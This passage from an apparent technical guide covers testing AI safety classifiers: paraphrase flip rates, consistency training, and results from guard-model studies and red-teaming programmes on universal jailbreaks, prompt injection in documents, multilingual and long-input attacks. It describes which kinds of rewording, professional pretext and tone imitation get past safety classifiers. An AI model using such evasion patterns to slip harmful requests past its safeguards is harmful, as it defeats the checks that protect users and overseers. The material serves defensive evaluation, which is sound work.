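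## Testing on rephrased inputs

A held-out source usually differs from the training data in topic, format and wording, so a high error rate on it doesn't show which difference caused the mistakes. A paraphrase test changes only the wording. It also needs no new labelling, because a rewording that keeps a prompt's meaning also keeps its label.

### The procedure

The developer takes a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless and has a language model write several rewordings of each. A second model or a person compares every rewording with its original and discards any that change the request. The classifier then scores the remaining versions.

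Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.91 and its four rewordings score 0.88, 0.84, 0.62 and 0.38. At a threshold of 0.5, the last rewording gets through, so the prompt counts towards the label flip rate, which is the share of items for which at least one rewording with the same meaning changes the verdict. The developer should also report the gap between the highest and lowest scores, here 0.53. A prompt whose versions score between 0.55 and 0.99 does not flip at a threshold of 0.5, but it would at 0.6.

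The hard part is checking that a rephrased input keeps its original meaning. "How do I get into my flat without the key?" and "How do I get into a flat without the key?" differ by one word, but the person asking claims the flat as their own only in the first, so a classifier may be right to score them differently.

It helps to have one model rephrase the prompts and another check them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 make ordinary instructions sound alarming, for instance by asking for synonyms "that I can murder in my essay's opening paragraph". Claude Opus 5.5 then checked that the request was unchanged and that neither version was harmful. The team read ten of the pairs that passed and found that about two were still weak. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4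 rewrite prompts in five English dialects and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them back into standard English. Automatic scores for toxicity and meaning hardly differed between the back-translations and the originals.

Language models sometimes refuse to reword harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten in all five dialects. A test built this way can lack the most harmful prompts, so the developer should count the refusals and have people reword some of the refused prompts.

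### Why the number of rewordings matters

If each rewording of an item changes the verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected flip rate with $n$ rewordings is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=2\%$, 15 rewordings flip 26% of items. Nothing about the classifier has changed from a test with one rewording, which would flip 2%.

In practice, flips are correlated across rewordings of the same prompt, because the rewordings share its difficulty. A prompt that scores 0.52 may flip after almost any edit, while one that scores 0.99 rarely will. Rewordings by the same language model also share patterns of phrasing. The second row of the table shows an extreme case in which 4% of items flip on half of their rewordings and the rest never flip.

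| Rewordings per item | 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, independent flips | 2.0% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 63.6% |
| Flip rate, flips confined to 4% of items | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In both rows, 2% of all rewordings change the verdict. A developer should therefore report that percentage and the number of rewordings next to the flip rate, and compare two classifiers only on the same rewordings. The first row also suggests why a classifier that looks stable on a handful of rewordings can still fail when someone deliberately searches for a wording it misses, which the next section covers.

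The flip rate does not depend on whether the verdicts are correct. A classifier that flags everything has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that misses every version of an attack.

### Six guard models and reworded replies

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports the most detailed paraphrase test of guard models. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the assistant's responses, not users' prompts, so their flip rates do not directly measure how input classifiers behave. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. In this paper, the score is the probability that a response is safe, so a low score leads to a block.

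In their opening example, one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would let the first refusal through and block the second. The two aren't perfect paraphrases, since only the second calls the conversation unsafe, but neither contains anything harmful.

For the main test, Pinneri and Louizos used material from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. They sorted the responses into bands by the score of the original wording and calculated the flip rate for each band.

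| Guard model | Originals scoring 0 to 0.25 (unsafe) | 0.25 to 0.75 (ambiguous) | 0.75 to 1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising. The first column is more worrying, because it covers responses that the models had confidently classified as unsafe, and for 36 to 75% of these, at least one rewording was classified as safe. The percentages may be based on few responses, since several equal simple fractions such as 1/2, 3/4 and 3/5. The paper also doesn't report how many rewordings each response had.

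Some of the flips are probably correct, because the rewording changed the meaning. The same small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the rewordings and judged whether they kept the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. That figure may understate how many of the accepted rewordings kept their meaning, since only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were equivalent and a larger share of deliberate rewordings should be. But one published example pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access.", which allows authorised people in. Llama Guard 3 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 between the two.

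A smaller test avoids this problem by using rewordings that people wrote and checked. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." an average score of 0.98 across many user prompts, but for at least one prompt the score differed from that of the reference refusal by 0.96. An average can hide such rare failures, so the developer should also look at the largest differences.

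Pinneri and Louizos also report an average flip rate for each model, the unweighted mean of the rates for the three bands. This average is 44.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, but the share of all responses that flip depends on how many fall in each band. If 20 of 1,000 responses were in the unsafe band, 30 in the ambiguous band and 950 in the safe band, the rates in the table would produce about 37 flips, or 3.7%.

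This average can even fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier, moves scores between bands but never across 0.5. It lowered the larger ShieldGemma's average from 29.8% to 1.1%.

### Reworded user prompts

More recent studies have tested reworded prompts, though mostly with changes that go beyond paraphrase. Mishra and colleagues assembled 2,248 prompts that disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look suspicious. Of these, 750 surround the request with an argument that makes it sound legitimate. Of the harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when such an argument was added.

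The classifier ranked reworded prompts almost as well as the originals. For each type of rewording, Mishra and colleagues compared the original and reworded versions with the same set of ordinary prompts from the other class, and the AUC fell by at most 0.03. The persuasive versions still mostly scored higher than ordinary harmless prompts, but below the model's usual threshold.

Lowering the threshold would catch more reworded harmful prompts but also cause more false alarms. At a threshold that flags about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the harmless prompts in the reworded set. A paraphrase test with only harmful prompts would miss these false alarms.

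These problems did not show up on familiar data. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out prompts from familiar sources and 0.811 on the reworded set. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class fell from at least 0.998 to about 0.81, and a classifier that counts words and word pairs fell from between 0.96 and 0.98 to 0.75. The drop can't be attributed to wording alone, because the reworded set also contains different requests, some of which may be harder to classify in any form.

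Changing a prompt's dialect is closer to a pure change of wording. Kim and colleagues rewrote 4,616 image-generation prompts in other dialects and tested three filters. One of them, an open classifier called NSFW-T, had a false-positive rate of 15.6% in standard American English, 43.8% in Chicano English, 32.4% in African American English and 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's Moderation API missed most of the prompts it should have flagged. Its recall was only 30.0% on the standard versions, and recall fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English and 3.1 points in African American English.

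These net changes set a lower limit on the flip rate. If the false-positive rate rises by 28 points, at least 28% of the harmless prompts have flipped, and more if some flipped the other way. The team also added random typos until a prompt's embedding had moved as far as it did in dialect. The effects of dialect and typos still differed by up to 28 points, so the dialect effect was not just a reaction to unfamiliar text.

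An average over several styles can hide a failure on one of them. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful prompts in Bengali and English, Llama Guard 4 flagged 81.5% of the prompts overall but only 51.5% in an English version that used authority as a pretext for the request.

### Training a classifier to be consistent

A developer can also use rewordings to train the classifier. The method of Pinneri and Louizos needs no labels, because it takes its target from the model's own scores:

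1. Score all versions of a response with the current model.
2. Convert each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Measure whether the scores have a long tail on one side.
4. Choose one target for the whole set, depending on the direction of the tail.
5. Adjust the model to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.

The third step uses Bowley's skewness, where $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the log-odds lie:

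$$B=\frac{Q_3+Q_1-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

Suppose five versions have safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The skewness is 0.60, meaning a few versions look much safer than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30. The target is the 75th percentile if a few versions look much less safe than the rest, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

A simple average would give a target of 0.53 in this example, so the model would learn to classify all five versions as safe even though it had classified three of them as unsafe. Across the three larger guard models, averaging lowered the mean flip rate in the ambiguous band to 14%, compared with 29% for the skew-based target. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses that people labelled for safety, fell by 0.7% in relative terms with averaging and rose by 2.75% with the skew-based target. In some models, averaging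 raised the scores so much that no response remained in the unsafe band, and such a model rarely flips because it classifies nearly everything as safe. Using the median as the target also reduced accuracy.

The next table shows the results of training with the skew-based target. The two middle columns count changes of verdict, with the responses split at 0.5.

| Guard model | Average of the three bands | Flip rate, original called unsafe | Flip rate, original called safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
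|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
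| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The gains look smaller when judged by verdicts. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the paper's three band rates after training average 27.8%, not 24.7%. At the 0.5 cut-off, all six models flipped less often on responses they labelled unsafe, but five flipped more often on responses they labelled safe. If Llama Guard 3 8B labelled more than about nine responses safe for each one it labelled unsafe, and training did not change that ratio, its overall flip rate rose.

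Accuracy improved in five of the six models, a change that temperature scaling cannot produce at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Calibration improved in four models and got worse in both versions of Granite Guardian.

Pinneri and Louizos then tested styles that were absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. These caused many more flips than ordinary rewordings. Before training, between 6 and 49% of confidently safe responses flipped, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% in every model for ordinary rewordings. Training lowered the flip rate in all three bands for both ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian. The larger Granite Guardian's rate rose in two of the three bands, from 68.9 to 72.0% for ambiguous responses and from 18.9 to 26.9% for safe ones. Both Llama Guard models also flipped more often on safe responses after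 training.

Consistency training can also make an input classifier miss attacks it already catches. If the model misses four versions of an attack and catches the fifth, the training target will follow the four misses, and the model will learn to miss the fifth too. Rewordings that change the meaning cause a related problem, since the model learns to ignore a difference that matters.

Developers who have labels can avoid the first risk by giving each rewording the label of its original. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, did this for a detector of instructions hidden in tool outputs. They trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

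$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{reworded}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives reworded attacks more weight, which can make the detector harder to evade but may also cause it to remove more harmless text. Kim and colleagues removed the bias in the NSFW-T filter by retraining it on equal shares of standard English and the five dialects, keeping the total amount of data the same. Most of the benefit came from including enough dialect in the training data, and a loss that focuses on the worst group added little.

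More labelled data does not always make a classifier robust to persuasive framing. Mishra and colleagues tested a detector called Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Slang, misspellings and similar changes lowered its AUC by 0.08 when it was trained on 100 examples per class, but by only 0.02 when it was trained on 2,000. Persuasive framing still lowered its AUC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the language model. It did not lower the AUC of a linear probe trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, so the design of the classifier matters as well as the data.

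### Rewordings in the validation set

All versions of a prompt must stay in the same split, just as all variants of a template must. Kim et al. and Mishra et al. both divided their data this way.

To compare checkpoints, the developer can count a harmful prompt as caught only if the classifier flags every version of it, and count a harmless prompt as a false alarm if the classifier flags any version. The table gives invented results for two checkpoints.

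| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts: original flagged | 94% | 92% |
| Harmful prompts: every version flagged | 70% | 83% |
| Harmless prompts: original flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless prompts: at least one version flagged | 9% | 7% |

A looks slightly better on the original prompts, but B is much more reliable across rewordings. Unlike with the flip rate, a checkpoint can't do well on these measures together by giving every prompt the same verdict. One that flagged every prompt would score 100% on both the second row and the last. Both measures get stricter as the number of rewordings grows, so that number has to be the same for every checkpoint. As with the variants of a template, the developer should calculate confidence intervals from the number of original prompts, not the number of versions.

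The final test should include some styles and some rewriting models that appear in neither training nor validation. For example, one language model could write slang and formal versions for training, another could write indirect questions for validation, and a third could write legal language for the test. If the same model writes all of them, the classifier may score well by adapting to that model's writing patterns. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge this risk in their study and recommend testing on rewordings written by people. Misspellings and other character-level changes should form a separate group, since a classifier may handle them quite differently from new phrasing.

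*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small test that illustrates the value of testing on new wording, although the attacks were hidden in business documents rather than user prompts. A detector with a reported F1 of 1.000 caught none of 30 attacks that imitated the tone of the surrounding text. The full system, which combines this detector with others, caught 22. These included all six attempts to steal data but only one of six attempts to extract the system prompt, so developers should break down results by type of attack as well as by style.

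## Testing on adversarial inputs and on new kinds of traffic

A paraphrase test samples ordinary ways of wording a request, but an attacker keeps changing the wording until something gets through. New customers may also send prompts unlike any the developer has collected. A good average on the validation set does not limit how badly the classifier can do in either case.

### Averages, worst cases and changed samples

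Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the classifier misjudges prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The validation error estimates an average over $P$, the mix of prompts that the developer's sources produce:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ell(x)\right]$$

An attacker chooses from a set $A$ of harmful prompts that would all serve the same purpose, and needs only one that the classifier misses. What matters then is

$$\max_{x\in A}\ell(x)$$

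which is 1 as soon as a single miss exists. For most classifiers one does exist, so the protection lies in how hard it is to find. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, about 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of success. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, and recall on those later prompts may be close to zero while recall on the validation set is still 99%.

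Suppose traffic shifts so that a share $q$ of it is of a kind that the validation set lacks, and the error rate on the rest is $R$. The overall error rate can then be anywhere between $(1-q)R$ and $(1-q)R+q$. If $R$ is 1% and $q$ is 20%, the range is 0.8% to 20.8%. Only labelled prompts of the new kind can narrow it.

### Ten guard models on public and newly written prompts

The simplest check is to write prompts that no classifier has seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, with 800 harmful and 500 harmless according to the counts per category. (The listed sources add up to 100 more than the stated total.) The other 145 were new, and 135 of those were labelled harmful. Most of the new prompts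 give a professional reason for the request, such as research or a company security review. The table shows six of the models.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Drop (points) | Harmless prompts judged correctly, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
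| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

Young suggests that the best models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise. The new set has 145 prompts, so the accuracies on it are uncertain by about 8 points either way, and chance cannot explain a 57-point drop. However, the two sets also differ in ways other than novelty.

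One difference between the two sets is the share of harmful prompts, which is 93% in the new set and 62% in the public one. A program that flagged everything would therefore be right on 93% of the new prompts and 62% of the public ones, so it would appear to generalise best. The two models with the smallest drops also wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts.

Recall, which the mix does not affect, can be estimated from the published figures to within a few points. For Qwen3Guard it was about 90% on the public prompts and between 29 and 36% on the new ones, so its drop is real. For Granite Guardian 3.2 5B it was about 50% on the public prompts and between 46 and 53% on the new ones. That model generalised well only in the sense that its accuracy was already low on the public prompts and had little room to fall.

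The new prompts were probably also harder. Across all ten models, the error rate was 9 to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, whose requests are openly harmful. It was 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks, and 77 to 97% on five of the new categories. The models got more than half of the public jailbreaks wrong, so publication alone evidently doesn't make a prompt easy. Error rates can also differ widely between public sets. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard that Harsh and colleagues tested caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another public collection of forbidden requests.

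Some of the labels are debatable. One published example is a request that a shop ignore its return policy, and another is a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard model with a narrower definition of harm could reasonably allow both. The paper also doesn't explain whether Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", counted as a flag, which can change recall greatly.

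Young did not check whether the benchmark prompts were in any model's training data, and concedes that the results can't prove they were. A developer could distinguish this explanation from the effect of professional pretexts by adding pretexts to the public benchmark prompts and by writing new prompts without them. If recall falls only when a pretext is added, the pretext is the cause. If it also falls on new prompts without pretexts, the classifier has probably learned the benchmark. Mishra and colleagues' results on persuasive framing suggest that pretexts alone can cause much of the drop in recall, at least for Llama Guard 3 8B.

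The study also found errors unrelated to judging harm. Two guard models answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template around the prompt, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. A developer should therefore test with the template the product will use and decide beforehand how the system handles a reply that contains no verdict.

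### Organised red-teaming

A fixed set of prompts, even a new one, does not adapt to the classifier. In organised red-teaming, the developer recruits people to try to break the system, lets them see how it responds so they can adjust their prompts, and pays them for successes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a large programme of this kind at Anthropic, which tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one classifier for prompts and another for replies.

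The participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 per report. They had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail. Participants knew the design of the system, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had counted.

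Participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions, though nine reports answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, as four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

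Two problems lay outside the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automatic grading and contained less useful information than their scores implied. One report that seemed to answer every question benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Red-teaming should therefore cover the whole deployed system.

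This version of the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a system that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It blocked more than 95% of prepared jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The held-out part of this test contained 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the classifier's training data. But no human attackers had tried to break this second system. The paper's abstract mentions both the thousands of hours of human attacks and the 0.38 points, which readers could mistake for results from one system.

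The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure how much the input classifier contributed. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The team also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones were more robust. Comparisons of finished products, including those by Young and by Harsh and colleagues, show no such pattern, probably because the products also differ in training data and definitions of harm.

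Cunningham and colleagues continued the work with eight target questions and four systems. They called a finding high-risk if it led a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Findings that answered all eight questions | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
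| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.050% |

Failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. The system in the first row had the same general design as the 2025 system and used thresholds a product could use, yet participants found four methods that worked on every question. By their own estimates, the methods took an average of 27 hours to find.

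Testers attacked the last system for about 1,736 hours and made one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. One finding in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8 per 100,000, which is above the rate in the first row. If the last system had the same rate as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The payments, questions and underlying models also changed between programmes. The steady fall in the rates is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much safer the last system is.

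Results also depend on who attacks the system. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in stages, but experts working outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. A count of successful attacks also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack method lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may receive worse answers. The difference between the two methods suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

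Neither paper compares checkpoints from one training run, so neither shows whether stopping earlier makes a classifier harder to attack. To compare two checkpoints fairly, a developer needs attacks that testers developed against neither, or with equal effort against both. Suppose testers find 50 prompts that get past checkpoint A, and checkpoint B catches 30 of them. B looks much better, but A's recall on these prompts is zero because the testers selected prompts that A missed. If they had worked against B instead, they might have found 50 prompts that B missed, of which A would catch 30.

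### New languages

Many guard models learn mainly from English data. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and compared them with eight existing classifiers. The table gives F1 scores (%) on prompts in English and in other languages. MultiJail and XSafety are multilingual safety benchmarks. The third set consists of English prompts from OpenAI, machine-translated into the other languages.

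| Guard model | MultiJail: English | MultiJail: other languages | XSafety: English | XSafety: other languages | OpenAI set: English | OpenAI set: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 | 79.9 | 61.5 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 26.0 | 70.9 | 49.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 69.5 |

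On all three benchmarks, MD Judge scored higher than Llama Guard 3 on English prompts but lower on other languages, so choosing between them on English results would select the worse model for other languages. Even PolyGuard, which was trained in 17 languages, lost half its F1 on XSafety. A multilingual test should also report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

The OpenAI set gives the cleanest comparison because its requests are the same in every language. The drops there are smaller, between 5 and 21 points. Machine-translated prompts may understate the difficulty, however, because they lack local slang and references and tend to keep the structure of the English. About three quarters of PolyGuard's own training examples are machine translations. *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, also points out this dependence.

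Kumar and colleagues had three people judge 50 examples in each of 16 languages, and the majority verdict on a translated example almost always matched the verdict on the English version. The judges agreed much less with one another about what was harmful (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.46), which limits how well a classifier can score against the labels.

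A classifier needs testing even in the languages it is listed as supporting. *PL-Guard* names Thai as one of the eight languages Llama Guard supports, but Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11.5% of toxic Thai tweets in tests by Kumar and colleagues. It also flagged only 27% and 40% of the toxic texts in two English collections, so part of the problem is that the model and the collections define harm differently. Without the English figures, a developer could easily have blamed the language for all the missed Thai tweets.

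### Long inputs and conversations

The most detailed evidence on input length comes from the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, and set the thresholds on short single prompts. To test long inputs, they combined requests with whole public codebases. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful versions, the attack came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last piece of code.

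The conversations are synthetic. The harmful ones start innocently and become malicious after several turns, and the harmless ones discuss security throughout without becoming malicious. The table gives error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash given a written instruction.

| How the classifier combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
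|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Highest single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

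The six classifiers differ by only 5 points on short attacks, but on long ones they range from missing almost none to missing almost all. Simple arithmetic explains the two extremes. Suppose 50 tokens of a short attack score 4 and another 50 score −1. The average is 1.5, so a probe that averages token scores flags the prompt. Adding 900,000 harmless tokens that score −1 lowers the average to almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives long prompts many more chances to cause a false alarm. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless 100-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token one 59% of the time.

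The probe in the fourth row flags a prompt when the average score over ten neighbouring tokens is high, so a single odd token rarely triggers it and distant text cannot dilute the score. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for further experiments. It did nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train.

Conversations remained difficult for every classifier, even though the probes had trained on some. The false-positive rates on conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably included only 61 harmless conversations. With so few, a rate of 20% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

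For many designs in the study, one of the 100 trained versions did much better on the test sets than the version the team chose for its low validation loss. Some of that advantage is luck, but the team suggests that a better mix of validation data might have led to a better choice. A developer could add long prompts to the validation set without training on them, since scoring them once per checkpoint takes far less compute than using them throughout training.

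### Real traffic and benchmarks

Benchmarks and real traffic differ in the kinds of harm they contain. Kumar and colleagues found that non-violent crime and hate were the most common kinds in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that includes synthetic prompts, while sex crimes and sexual content were the most common in two collections of real chatbot conversations. A validation set built from WildGuardMix would therefore give little weight to the errors that matter most in those conversations.

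The share of harmful prompts a classifier catches can rise or fall when the prompts come from a different source. MD Judge flagged 97% of the harmful prompts in Salad-Data, a safety benchmark, and 64% of those in ToxicChat, which come from real users. Llama Guard 2 flagged 16% and 23% respectively. In the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, the five models with the highest recall caught at least 99% of the HarmBench prompts but only 62 to 80% of the toxic passages in a collection of naturally occurring text.

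A classifier's false-positive rate can differ between public data and a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Testing on WildChat roughly predicted the level of refusals, but not that one system would refuse almost twice as many requests as the other.

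Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their probe on a different kind of traffic from the kinds used for training and validation. They took harmless training prompts from one Google product and the validation and test prompts from another, using only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for the test. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of these test prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3%.

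### A test plan

A developer can combine these methods in one plan. The sizes below are a reasonable minimum for a product that must keep false positives near 0.1%.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 400 | 3,000 |
| Sources left out of training, at least four | 400 from each | 400 from each |
| Rewordings | 400 originals with five versions each | 400 originals with five versions each |
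| Each language the product supports | 400 | 400 |
| Long inputs | 400, with the request in different positions | 400, similar in length and topic |
| Conversations | 400 that become harmful | 400 on the same topics that do not |
| Known attack methods | 400, by people whose prompts are not in the training data | 400 in the same styles |
| Recent product traffic | – | 50,000, mostly unlabelled |
| Live red-teaming | As many attempts as the budget allows | Traffic sample at the same threshold |

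With 400 harmful prompts, a measured recall of 90% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. With 400 harmless ones, a measured false-positive rate of 2% is accurate to within about 1.4 points. This is enough to notice a serious failure in one language or format, but measuring much lower rates requires more data. If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below 0.1%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, not variants of a few templates.

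Testing on a large sample of recent traffic takes little human labour, because people only have to read the prompts that the classifier flags. If it flags 0.1% of 50,000 prompts, they read about 50, and the resulting estimate of the false positive rate is accurate to about 0.03 percentage points. This method does not measure recall, because nobody reads the prompts that the classifier passes.

For every set except the last two, the developer should build a second set of the same kind, from different sources where possible. One is used to choose checkpoints, designs and thresholds, and the other stays unused until those choices are final. The newest product traffic and live red-teaming of the finished system should never influence the choice of the version they measure. If red-teaming leads to retraining, the successful attacks can go into the next training or validation set, but the next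 version should be tested with new attacks, preferably by new people.

This rule is easy to break by accident. When Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a text classifier, they picked the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so choosing the weights this way probably had only a small effect on the result.

A short round of red-teaming against a strong classifier will often find nothing. At the rate in the last row of Anthropic's table, 20,000 attempts would produce a high-risk finding about 10% of the time. The developer should therefore report the result along with the number of attempts, the hours spent, the testers' experience and the time to the first success. The same report should include refusals of ordinary traffic, measured on the same version of the classifier at the same threshold.

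Each test set needs both harmful and harmless prompts because a change in format can affect them in opposite ways. On long inputs, the probe that took the highest token scores had perfect recall but flagged four fifths of the harmless prompts. It would have tied for the best result in the study if the set had contained only harmful prompts. The probe that averaged all tokens missed nearly every attack on long inputs, which a set of only harmless prompts would not have shown.

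The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones in everything but intent. For long inputs, the developer can use the same code but replace the attack with an ordinary question. For prompts with a professional pretext, security staff, chemists or doctors can supply questions they ask at work. If the harmless prompts were random small talk, a classifier could pass the test simply by flagging every prompt that mentions a security review.

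## Setting the blocking threshold

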